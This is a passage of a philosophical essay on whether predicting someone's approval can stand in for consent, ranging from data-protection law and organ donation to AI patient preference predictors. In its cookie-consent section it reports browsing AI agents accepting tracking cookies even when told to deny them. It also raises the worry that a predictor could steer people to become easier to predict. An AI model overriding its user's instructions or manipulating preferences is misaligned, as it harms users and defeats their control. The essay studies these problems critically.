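Suppose Ben, tired of Ana's requests, tells her, "From now on, take it whenever you think I'd say yes." Ana still has to predict his answer each time, but he has now actually agreed to let her act on her prediction. This is a *prior authorisation*, an act of consent that lets someone else make certain later decisions by predicting what the person who gave it would approve. On one view, such an act is what makes it legitimate to rely on predictions.

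Norval and Henderson take this view of research on social media data. They imagine a databank that people choose to join, answering a few example questions about what they would share and with whom. A model then handles researchers' requests item by item, with the person's "full oversight". The person's single broad agreement covers many small decisions that few people would want to make themselves.

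A researcher could also use the model on strangers, predicting which of them would agree to take part and copying their profiles. The model might be as accurate for them as it is in the databank, but Norval and Henderson think the researcher would still have ethical and legal duties to them. They conclude that nobody should use any form of consent prediction without the person's "prior knowledge and informed permission".

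### What Ben has agreed to

Ben's permission improves Ana's position on every account of consent. He has spoken, as the performative account requires. He has adopted a general policy, which an attitudinal theorist can treat as waiving his objection even to errands he has never thought about. And he has used his final say, although only to choose a method, not to decide on each loan.

His sentence is ambiguous. Suppose Ana makes a sensible guess and takes the bicycle on a Thursday when Ben would have refused, and he misses a dentist's appointment as a result. If he meant "take it when I would in fact say yes", she had no permission, and she wronged him even if nobody should blame her. If he meant "take it when you reasonably think I would say yes", she had permission, and the missed appointment is his bad luck. Only the second meaning protects Ana if she guesses wrong, and Bolinger thinks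 this protection is much of the point of consent.

People who authorise software need to know which of these meanings they are agreeing to. Any predictor is sometimes wrong, and under the second meaning the user bears the consequences when a reasonable prediction turns out to be mistaken. The word "reasonably" also limits the permission. If Ben trusted Ana because she knows his week, he did not authorise a guess based only on what 95 colleagues say.

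A stricter view of consent mostly rules out both meanings. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of consent for software agents, in which one party authorises another to take a particular action for a stated goal, on terms both have accepted. The authorisation is active while its starting condition holds and its expiry condition does not. If the agent, the action, the goal or the terms change, the parties need a new consent.

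Apeiron and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shopping site that infers from a customer's browsing that she is pregnant. The site starts recommending pregnancy products before she has said she wants such recommendations. She may have accepted recommendations in general, and the site may be right about what she would buy, but on this model her consent does not cover these recommendations.

Ben could reply that Ana always does the same thing, which is to ride his bicycle across town. That is a fair answer for a bicycle, because he can picture nearly everything his permission might lead to. Someone who connects an AI assistant to her email, bank account and medical records, and tells it to do whatever she would approve of, cannot picture the consequences so fully. How many decisions an authorisation covers probably matters less than whether the person who gave it understood how badly those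 decisions could turn out.

### Terms that would give it weight

Ben could write Ana a more careful note:

*Until the end of June, Ana may take my bicycle for trips in town whenever she reasonably thinks I'd agree. Not overnight, and never on Thursdays. She texts me each time. If I tell her she guessed wrong, she goes by that in future. I can end this with a text.*

The opening sentence specifies who may act, for what purpose and for how long. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends similar detail to organisations that use AI agents. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) suggests letting people consent separately by category of data, type of use and recipient, perhaps with lists of what they allow and forbid. The UK's equivalent, the ICO, warns in a January 2026 report that organisations may define their purposes too broadly to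 let agents take on open-ended tasks.

Ben excludes overnight loans and Thursdays because an apology wouldn't make up for a mistake then. These exclusions work best if Ana can apply them without predicting what Ben wants, just as Arthur could apply a rule that he must ask before deleting anything.

Without Ana's texts, Ben would learn about her guesses only when he found the rack empty, and he couldn't correct mistakes he didn't know about. Giving notice brings back some of the burden the authorisation was supposed to remove, though reading a weekly list takes less time than answering fifty questions. Norval and Henderson mention a more cautious arrangement in which the model predicts an answer and the person confirms it before anything happens, which is closer to asking with a suggested answer.

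A correction should change the next prediction as well as repair the last mistake. If Ana returns the bicycle and apologizes but makes the same guess a week later, the correction has helped Ben very little.

The power to withdraw protects Ben only if he remembers to use it. Apeiron and colleagues hold that consent given by an act ends only by another act, so that both parties know when it has ended. In their example, a parent who lends a child the car and then falls asleep is still giving permission through the night. By the same rule, if Ben silently changed his mind in May, Ana would still have his permission. An end date limits how long she could go on acting on a permission he no longer wants to give. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the Spanish data protection authority has urged the public not to give AI agents permanent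 authorisations, to set clear limits, and to review what the agents have stored about them.

### Changed minds and unforeseen cases

Predictions can sometimes adapt to changed preferences better than fixed instructions can. If Ben starts cycling to an evening class on Tuesdays, an observant Ana will stop expecting a yes on Tuesdays, even though his note hasn't changed. But she needs fresh evidence to notice this, and a databank that relied on a few answers from the day a person joined would have none.

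If Ana comes to suspect that Ben no longer wants the arrangement at all, she should ask him. He let her predict whether he would lend the bicycle, but it would be a stretch to read his note as also letting her predict whether he still wants the arrangement.

Other cases fall outside what Ben had in mind. A film crew offers Ana £200 to use the bicycle in a scene, and she thinks he would be delighted. His note doesn't cover film crews, and he has never faced a similar choice, so her permission and her evidence are both weakest here. The safest rule is that Ana asks Ben about any new kind of decision.

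AI systems may constantly raise new kinds of decision. In a 2018 article summarised by the IEEE Computer Society, Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg argued that these systems draw unforeseeable connections between pieces of information, which makes it hard to tell people what they are agreeing to. They recommended continual consent within an ongoing partnership instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it notice. That would handle surprises better than one signature, but the person would have to answer another question at each renewal.

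### A living will with a predictor

Medicine is a hard test for prior authorisation because an incapacitated patient cannot correct a mistake or withdraw. Some bioethicists have proposed personalised predictors that would estimate a patient's treatment choices from her writings, medical records or earlier answers. Annoni argued that such tools risk reducing a patient's decisions to presumed preferences.

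In 2025, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, two critical care doctors, responded in *Beyond presumed autonomy* by proposing a living will that includes a predictor. While the patient is still competent, she formally consents to the use of the predictor, then checks that the living will fits her values and her changing preferences. If she later cannot decide, the tool she has endorsed gives her doctors guidance about the situation she is actually in. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya think that handing over a patient's autonomy completely and without checks would probably be inappropriate.

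Reviewing the predictions in advance lets the patient correct them while she still can. If the predictor predicts that she would accept a feeding tube and the idea horrifies her, she can say so and see whether later predictions improve. Requiring her consent also answers Mainz's objection, since a patient who hates the idea of a statistical model choosing for her won't sign. By signing, a patient uses her own authority, much as she would by appointing her sister to decide for her.

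But she can endorse only what she has seen. She may have tried the predictor on twenty imagined illnesses and then suffer one that was not among them. If the hospital keeps improving the model after she loses capacity, her doctors will be using a version she did not approve, but if the hospital freezes it, the model may not cover newer treatments. She could give a relative the power to overrule the model, who could correct its mistakes when she no longer can.

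The proposal also does not cover patients who never sign such a document. A prediction may still be useful evidence in their case, but nobody can justify using it by saying that they agreed to it.

### When the authorisation is itself a default

Suppose the office manager installs smart locks on the bicycle rack. An app opens a lock when it predicts that the bicycle's owner would agree to a loan. The app is on by default for everyone. Owners can switch it off, but Ben has never changed the setting.

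The manager might say that Ben authorised the predictions by leaving the app on. As with any opt-out rule, that depends on whether he knew about the setting and how easily he could change it. If he never heard of the app, he hasn't authorised anything. The manager could answer that Ben would probably have accepted the app if someone had asked, but that is another prediction, which needs its own authorisation. On the view that permission makes prediction legitimate, authorisation has to start with something Ben actually did.

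The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, includes a similar requirement in its definition of consent. Consent must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Under the regulation's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

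The leading case on pre-ticked boxes concerns Planet49, which ran an online lottery in Germany in 2013. The entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that tracked entrants' browsing for advertising. A federation of consumer organisations sued. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a box users must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent.

The court reasoned that nobody could tell whether a user who left the box ticked had agreed, because he might not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. It added that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough to show consent to the cookies, since consent has to be specific. Linklaters' *Consent by scrolling or swiping* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, also holds that website visitors do not show consent merely by continuing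 to scroll.

This test is stricter than Saunders's view that silence can be consent to organ donation if people know the rule and can easily object. Under the GDPR, leaving a setting unchanged isn't consent, however well the setting is publicised. Ben's lock app would fail the test if the manager relied on Ben's consent to process his personal data. Even a signed authorisation could fail if it were as vague as "whatever you think I'd agree to".

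However, the law sometimes lets an organisation use personal data without consent on the basis of its "legitimate interests", if the interests of the people affected do not outweigh them. In October 2026, the governments of the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would explicitly let companies develop and run AI systems on that basis. This is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). A company that relied on such a rule would not be claiming that people had agreed.

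### When software clicks "accept"

A clear affirmative action, such as a click, is useful evidence of consent partly because a person normally performs it. When an AI agent browses the web for someone, the agent may click while the user is doing something else.

Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, tested what agents do when a cookie dialog blocks a website. They built mock websites, including weather, shopping and social media pages, and varied the design of the dialog in nine ways. Six language models, all older than the current generation, browsed the sites in 24,120 trials. In some trials the agent was given only its task. In others the instructions also told it to deny all cookies, and in a third set the instructions presented the task as an emergency.

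With no extra instruction, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5 percent of the trials in which they explicitly answered the dialog. When instructed to deny all cookies, they still accepted in 14.4 percent. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini accepted 46.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 1.8 percent of the time. The table shows acceptance rates for six of the nine designs.

| Cookie dialog | No extra instruction | Told to deny all cookies |
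|---|---|---|
| No button for declining | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Pre-ticked boxes | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Plain control version | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

These agents do not seem to have been predicting their users' approval. Their acceptance rate fell from 95.1 to 61.8 percent when the only change was which button the website highlighted, which presumably doesn't affect how a user feels about tracking. Saito and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to take the easiest path to finishing the task. Newer models may follow an instruction to refuse more reliably, but an agent without one would still need some way to learn what the user wants.

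Saito and colleagues doubt that clicks like these meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific and informed. Tracking systems often treat them as permission anyway, and users usually have to search through a site's settings to reverse them. The website's operator cannot tell whether a click reflects the user's decision or only the agent's, which is a new form of the problem the court identified in the Planet49 case.

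Data protection authorities have begun to respond. In its guide for organisations, which does not cover private use at home, the AEPD warns that an agent might consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack. It says that organisations should not let agents give consent automatically "without some kind of control". Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026 that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents.

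In *Innovation opportunities*, Britain's ICO also expresses interest in agents that would read cookie statements and compare them with their users' preferences. In a survey it commissioned, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings. A careful agent might therefore reflect these people's wishes better than their own hurried clicks do.

If a user has told her agent to refuse advertising cookies everywhere, the agent is passing on a decision she has already made. The European Commission proposed something similar in 2025: people could save their choices in a browser, which would send them to every site. TechGDPR's *Conditional consent* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection bodies strongly welcomed the idea, but the position that governments agreed in October does not require browsers to do this.

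An agent that infers from a user's browsing history that she would accept a site's cookies has no decision of hers to pass on. Her general permission to "handle the pop-ups" is an affirmative act, but it is probably too vague to be specific and informed consent to tracking by companies she has never heard of. Refusing on a prediction is less of a problem, because wrongly declining cookies may inconvenience her but gives nobody permission to do anything to her.

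## Whether acting wrongly is worse than holding back wrongly

Anyone who predicts approval instead of asking can make two mistakes. A *wrongful action* is acting when the person would have refused, and a *wrongful omission* is holding back when the person would have agreed. For example, a browsing agent can wrongly accept cookies or wrongly refuse them. If wrongful actions are much worse, a prediction has to be very reliable before anyone may act on it, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, it only has to be right more often than not.

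### Fewer mistakes

The philosopher Michael Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, argues that the two mistakes are equally bad in organ donation. He accepts that under an opt-out rule surgeons would remove organs from some people who did not want this, but he considers that "morally no worse" than failing to take organs from people who wanted to donate, which happens under an opt-in rule. He concludes that the United States should adopt whichever rule frustrates fewer wishes. Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, calls this the Fewer Mistakes Argument.

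Suppose 100 people die without recording a decision, and 70 of them wanted to donate their organs while 30 did not. Surgeons would frustrate 30 people's wishes by taking organs from all of them, and 70 people's wishes by taking organs from none.

Gill does not think that doctors may treat living patients this way. MacKay explains in *Opt-out and consent* that Gill distinguishes two models of respect for autonomy. Under the non-interference model, nobody may do anything to a person's body without explicit permission. Under the respect-for-wishes model, others should treat the body as the person wished. Gill applies the first model to competent people but thinks it makes no sense for the brain-dead, because someone has to do something with their bodies, whether or not they authorised it. So he applies the second model to them, and under that model, failing to follow a wish to donate is as bad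 as failing to follow a wish not to.

In practice, virtually every country lets surgeons take organs without the dead person's consent, usually if the family agrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs*. An opt-in country would therefore still use organs from some of the 70 willing people in this example. How many people's wishes go unmet under each rule depends largely on what families decide, and they may decide similarly under both.

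### A right to refuse

The encyclopedia reports that Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross think mistakenly taking organs is worse than mistakenly leaving them. In their view, people are entitled to stop surgeons from taking their organs, but they cannot demand that surgeons take them. *The role of the relatives in opt-in systems of postmortal organ procurement* (den Hartogh, 2011) similarly describes the right over one's body as basically negative. It forbids others to do things to the body without consent but does not entitle a person to other people's efforts. A transplant team that declines a willing donor's organs therefore does not violate the donor's rights.

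The bicycle case has the same asymmetry. If Ana takes the bicycle and Ben would have refused, she violates his right to it. If she walks because she wrongly thinks he would mind, she inconveniences only herself and doesn't wrong him.

This explains why the two mistakes differ in kind, but not how much worse one is than the other. Someone may care deeply about saving lives after they die, and failing to carry out that wish could be a serious loss even if it violates no right. Gill can also ask why a right that protects living people from interference should apply unchanged to a dead body, which others have to deal with in some way.

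### Whether donation resembles an emergency

Defenders of opt-out rules point out that doctors treat unconscious strangers even though some of these patients would have objected. The Institute of Medicine's *Presumed Consent* (2006) describes emergency treatment as the model for presuming consent from what a person would have decided. If doctors may risk acting wrongly in emergencies, perhaps surgeons may do the same when they remove organs.

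Den Hartogh (*In the best interests of the deceased*, 2011) rejects the comparison, arguing that the two cases differ in both the interests involved and the nature of the right not to be treated without consent.

Wrongly holding back is far worse for an emergency patient than for a willing organ donor. A patient wrongly denied a transfusion dies, while a donor whose organs are wrongly left alone has a wish go unfulfilled, and the person who may die is someone else. Counting the lives of people who need organs would strengthen the case for taking organs, but the argument would no longer be about respecting the donor's wishes. Den Hartogh concludes that any justification of opt-out systems should appeal to those patients' needs or to tacit consent.

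In his article on relatives, den Hartogh takes the performative view of consent, which treats consent as an act a person performs. An unconscious accident victim cannot consent, and usually never had a chance to decide about her treatment. In his view, the requirement of consent does not prevent doctors from treating her, so they do not override it when they do. But a potential organ donor has usually had years to decide, and many governments invite people to register.

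Den Hartogh also considers why so many people never register. Some are not interested enough to think about it. Many more favour transplantation in general but have doubts about their own case, because they worry about the burden on their relatives, distrust doctors or want their body left whole for a while. He concludes that silence normally indicates indifference or ambivalence, and that tossing a coin would represent such a person better than asking relatives to decide as the person would have.

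People who never formed a wish are a problem for Gill's count because they belong in neither the 70 nor the 30. But the complaint that surgeons acted against their wishes is also weaker, so a critic who still objects to taking their organs has to rely on the lack of permission.

### Asking while people can still answer

MacKay agrees with Gill that the non-interference model cannot settle how to treat a brain-dead person, but he replies that Gill should start earlier, while the person is still competent. A donor register collects people's decisions in advance, so the state can ask them.

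In MacKay's example, Dr Herrera is planning surgery on Kim, whom he has only recently met. She may need a blood transfusion, but he won't know until she is unconscious. He knows that a fair number of people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, but he doesn't know Kim's faith. MacKay thinks he must ask her beforehand, even though most patients would accept the blood. If he doesn't ask and she needs blood, he will have to make a guess during the operation that he could have avoided.

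MacKay limits doctors' duty to ask to cases where asking is not unreasonably burdensome, there is a real possibility that the decision will come up, and the choice is likely to matter to the person. He thinks donor registration meets all three conditions. The second is the least certain, because perhaps fewer than 1 percent of deaths allow organ retrieval. MacKay says that decisions about retrieval come up regularly, which is true of a country but not of any one citizen. Still, filling in a form takes so little effort that a small chance may be enough.

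He also thinks surgeons may take organs without consent if the person can no longer give it but had expressed a clear preference for donating. A survey showing that most people want to donate would not be enough, because it doesn't show what that person preferred.

MacKay's argument supports asking people more strongly than it counts against opt-out defaults, because a state can do both. The Netherlands, for example, writes to everyone and still treats silence as agreement. Some people will not answer however often the state asks, so Gill's question about which mistake is worse still applies to them.

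### Weighing the mistakes

A formula makes the disagreement more exact. Let *p* be the chance that the person would approve, *W* the loss from acting wrongly, *M* the loss from holding back wrongly, and *k* the loss from asking.

- Acting without asking causes a loss only if the person would have refused, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W.
- Holding back causes a loss only if the person would have agreed, so its expected loss is pM.
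- Asking costs k, assuming that the person answers truthfully and the asker respects the answer.

If p is the probability that a person would approve, W is how bad it is to act wrongly, and M is how bad it is to hold back wrongly, then acting is better than holding back when (1 − p)W is less than pM, or when p is greater than W/(W + M). Gill treats W and M as equal, so his threshold is one half, and a bare majority of willing people is enough. Veatch and Ross hold that W is larger. If W is ten times M, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

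For Ana, p is 0.95. The table sets M at 1 and k at 0.2, and shows her expected losses as W rises.

| W | Take the bicycle | Leave it | Ask Ben | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Take it |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 30 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Ask |

Asking is better than taking when W is greater than 4. If Ben were on a plane and Ana couldn't ask him, taking the bicycle would be better than leaving it as long as W was less than 19. Her forecast is equally good in both situations, but a much smaller W rules out acting on it when she can ask him.

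On the earlier rough estimates for the UK, between 23 and 48 of every 54 people who have recorded no decision would be willing to donate. If the true figure is 48, the same formula gives taking organs from all 54 a lower expected loss than taking none, as long as a wrongful removal is less than eight times as bad as a wrongful omission. If it is 23, taking none is better even if the two mistakes are equally bad. Gill therefore needs good evidence about these people in particular, as well as his claim that the mistakes are equally bad.

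Software designers have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could edit or discard the appointment, so W was small. *Value of Information* (2026) proposed that AI agents ask a question only when the expected improvement in the result justifies the user's time and effort.

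*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must either choose a repair itself or ask a person what went wrong. In its model, the person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, uninformative 15 percent of the time and wrong 5 percent of the time. A robot that diagnoses 40 percent of failures correctly should ask, because its expected penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80 percent accuracy, the penalties are 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting, so it should act. The break-even point is 59 percent accuracy. It rises to 82 percent if the penalty for asking is reduced, and if that penalty is large enough, the robot should never ask.

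Only the robot's own accuracy matters, even if a better diagnosis is possible. Similarly, Ben's sister might be able to predict his answer almost perfectly, but that doesn't help Ana unless Ana consults her.

### The value of being asked

So far, the formula assigns no loss to a correct guess, such as when Ana takes the bicycle and Ben would have agreed. If we accept Enoch's idea of sovereignty, a person's claim to the final say on matters that are theirs to decide, the formula seems to leave something out. Pallikkathayil's colleague, who would gladly lend a book but resents someone taking it unasked, would also think something is missing.

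People who value being asked for its own sake can add a fixed loss, *r*, whenever nobody asks. The expected loss is then (1 − p)W + r for acting, pM + r for holding back, and still k for asking. If W and M are both 1 and r is 0.3, Ana's expected loss from taking the bicycle rises from 0.05 to 0.35, and asking becomes the best choice.

Better predictions reduce the loss from wrongful actions, but they do not reduce r. Even if Ana were certain that Ben would agree, taking the bicycle without asking would result in a loss of r, so she should still ask whenever r is greater than k.

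Adding r to both sides does not affect the choice between acting and holding back. That fits MacKay's view of donor registration, since he thinks the state owes it to people to ask them, even if it never takes their organs. It fits the bicycle case less well, because Ben has no complaint if Ana neither asks for his bicycle nor takes it. If r applies only when she takes it, the threshold for acting rises to (W + r)/(W + M). Once r is as large as M, no forecast, however accurate, makes taking the bicycle better than leaving it.

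A survey gives some reason to think that people care about being asked. *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death* (Verheijde, Rady and McGregor, 2007) cites American figures in which about 57 percent of respondents opposed presumed consent, but only about three in ten said they would opt out. At least a quarter therefore opposed the rule without planning to opt out. Some may have objected to not being asked, but others may have been worried about other people or not expected to get round to opting out.

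Gill accepts something like r for competent people, because he thinks nobody may interfere with their bodies without permission, but he leaves it out for the brain-dead. MacKay includes it whenever his three conditions hold. Horvitz's calculation includes how much asking would bother the user but has no separate term for the user's claim to decide.

Other writers would make permission a requirement rather than one factor to weigh. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, propose that an AI agent keep a record of what its user has authorised, including the purpose and the expiry date. The agent first rules out every action the record does not cover, then compares the advantages and disadvantages of the rest. It may estimate how willing the user is, but this estimate "cannot substitute for actual permission", and only a verified act of consent can extend the record.

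A rule like Tang and colleagues' is stricter than making W very large. Even with W at 1,000, M still 1 and k still 0.2, Ana's best choice would be to take the bicycle without asking if she were 99.99 percent sure of Ben's approval. Under the rule, she could not do so however confident she was. This fits the performative account, on which no forecast amounts to permission.

Without exceptions, such a rule would also forbid waking a sleeping train passenger or giving blood to an unconscious woman. Den Hartogh answers that the requirement of consent does not prevent others from acting when a person cannot exercise their authority. That would allow both acts, but it would not excuse Ana, who could have gone upstairs and asked.

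## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who has a cardiac arrest at home. Paramedics revive her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen, and six months later her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. She left no advance directive, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the hospital to keep feeding her through a tube.

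Nobody can ask S. Substituted judgment is therefore only as good as people's ability to work out what she would have decided.

### How often relatives are right

Doctors usually ask the family what an incapacitated patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, collected studies that tested how well relatives and other representatives predict a patient's choices. Researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios and asked which treatments they would want, then separately asked each patient's representative to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. Patients had to say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

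*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The representatives correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68 percent of the time. Representatives picked by patients were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either.

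Talking about treatment in advance did not make predictions more accurate in those studies, but other evidence suggests that it can. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, representatives predicted more accurately after listening to the patient talk about her values. Median agreement across the studies in that review was 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent.

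An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a blind guess would have done. In a study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, and their relatives predicted the answer correctly 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

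The researchers also calculated kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Nearly all the patients and nearly all the relatives said yes, so chance would have produced about 95.1 percent agreement. The actual agreement was 96 percent, less than a fifth of the way from chance to complete agreement, so kappa was 0.18. On a question about joining one kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

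### Predicting from other people's answers

If relatives do so little better than guessing, statistics about other patients might predict a patient's choice as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75 percent said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise.

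Shalowitz and colleagues applied the rule to the scenarios from earlier studies that gave enough detail. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and relatives in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict "yes" if the description sounded hopeful and "no" if it sounded bleak.

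This rule gave the same answer for every patient in the same medical situation. People who knew the patients personally were no more accurate on average. But they may have been right about different patients than the rule was. If so, a doctor who had both the statistics and the family's opinion could predict better than with either alone.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a fuller version, the *patient preference predictor*. Its developers would survey a large, representative sample of the population, asking people which treatments they would want in various conditions and recording characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status. They would then look for characteristics that correlate with particular choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the program would estimate how likely she was to want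 each treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. His doctors would first look for evidence of his own wishes. If they found none but knew that 90 percent of highly educated Native American men over 50 did not want antibiotics in his condition, they would have strong evidence that he would not want them either.

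Hospitals could show such a figure to relatives who ask for it or to all relatives, follow it unless the family objects, or follow it whatever the family thinks. One large survey asked patients what they would want if the tool made predictions more accurate. Of those who answered, 54 percent wanted their family to receive the prediction, 18 percent wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7 percent wanted doctors to follow it regardless. Another 15 percent did not want anyone to use it.

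### Training a model on the patient's own material

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose a *personalised predictor* based on the individual patient. Developers would start with a large language model trained on general text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on material by or about her so that its answers resemble hers. After she lost capacity, her doctors could describe her condition and ask it what she would want.

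The model could be trained on the patient's emails, social media posts and health records. While still competent, she could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, or play games that make her trade one thing she values against another. Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating them more often in training. The model would also estimate how strongly she held her preferences and how much she would want her family involved. Most women of S's age and background might refuse tube feeding, while her own writing might suggest she would want it.

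In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues write that they have not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The version in the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* relies less on old emails. It is a "patient co-pilot" that takes people through structured scenarios to learn their priorities, such as comfort, independence and a longer life, so much of its evidence would come from asking them.

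### What the tests measured

Two early critics of the personalised predictor, Starke and Jox, later helped build the first machine-learning prototype of a preference predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

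The researchers trained three models. One used demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have in its records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They divided the participants into five groups and tested each model on one group after training it on the other four, repeating this for every group. The best average accuracy was 70.6 percent. All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

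Someone who always predicted "yes" to resuscitation would also have done fairly well here. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, which drew on the same survey programme, found that most Swiss adults aged 58 and over wanted it.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to two very different mistakes. Two tools could each be correct for 70 of 100 patients, while one leads doctors to resuscitate 30 people who did not want it and the other leads them to let 30 people die who wanted to live. A hospital that thinks one of these mistakes is much worse needs to know how often each occurs.

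*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the personalised predictor. Fifteen people aged 40 and over taught an agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, to make resuscitation decisions for them. They told it which daily activities and goals mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each, participants recorded their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, then commented on it. Their comments and choices went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

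The participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent had matched their original decision in only 56 cases (75 percent). Repeating each participant's previous answer would have predicted almost as well, matching 43 of the 60 decisions after the opening scenario, compared with the agent's 44.

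Changing one's mind after reading a good argument can be sensible, but it makes the agent look like a better predictor than it was. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises the related worry that a system rewarded for accuracy can improve its score by making people easier to predict, as video recommendations may draw viewers towards more extreme material. Sim and colleagues did not train their agent this way, so the nine reversals are not an example of Sharadin's mechanism, but they do suggest that people can be open to influence on such questions. The risk arises while a patient is still competent and using the tool, since the tool can't change what she wanted after she loses capacity.

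| Test | Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 151 scenarios from 16 studies | Relatives and other representatives | 68% |
| The easier scenarios from those studies | Relatives and other representatives | 78.4% |
| The same easier scenarios | One rule for every patient | 78.5% |
| Resuscitation, 1,811 Swiss participants | Best machine-learning model | 70.6% |
| Resuscitation, 15 workshop participants | Agent, judged by people's first answers | 75% |

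Only the two figures for the easier scenarios are directly comparable, because the other tests asked different people different questions.

### Checking an answer the patient cannot give

None of these tests involved a patient who had lost capacity. Earp and colleagues explain that such a test is difficult because there may be no record of what the patient wanted, and nobody can ask her. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never tell them whether they were right. If they treat her and she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before it.

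Researchers can't check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient wants at the time, so they ask healthy or at least competent people about imaginary illnesses. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing the predictions with what these people want shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. That would be better evidence, though it still wouldn't show what anyone wanted while unconscious. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that relatives may also predict less accurately in a real crisis than in a study, because they are under stress and have more medical facts to take in.

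People also sometimes change their own answers. Nine of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues revised at least one stated preference during a single workshop. A predictor that exactly reproduced someone's earlier answers would be wrong about any that the person later changed.

One of the most encouraging results that Earp and colleagues cite comes from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. They interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave the interviews to language models, which then answered survey questions as those people would. The models matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own when they took the survey again two weeks later. If participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, to take an invented figure, the models would have been right 68 percent of the time. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of around 85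 percent would be much better than most relatives achieve, but the study doesn't show that the models were that accurate. The survey also asked about social attitudes, not treatment.

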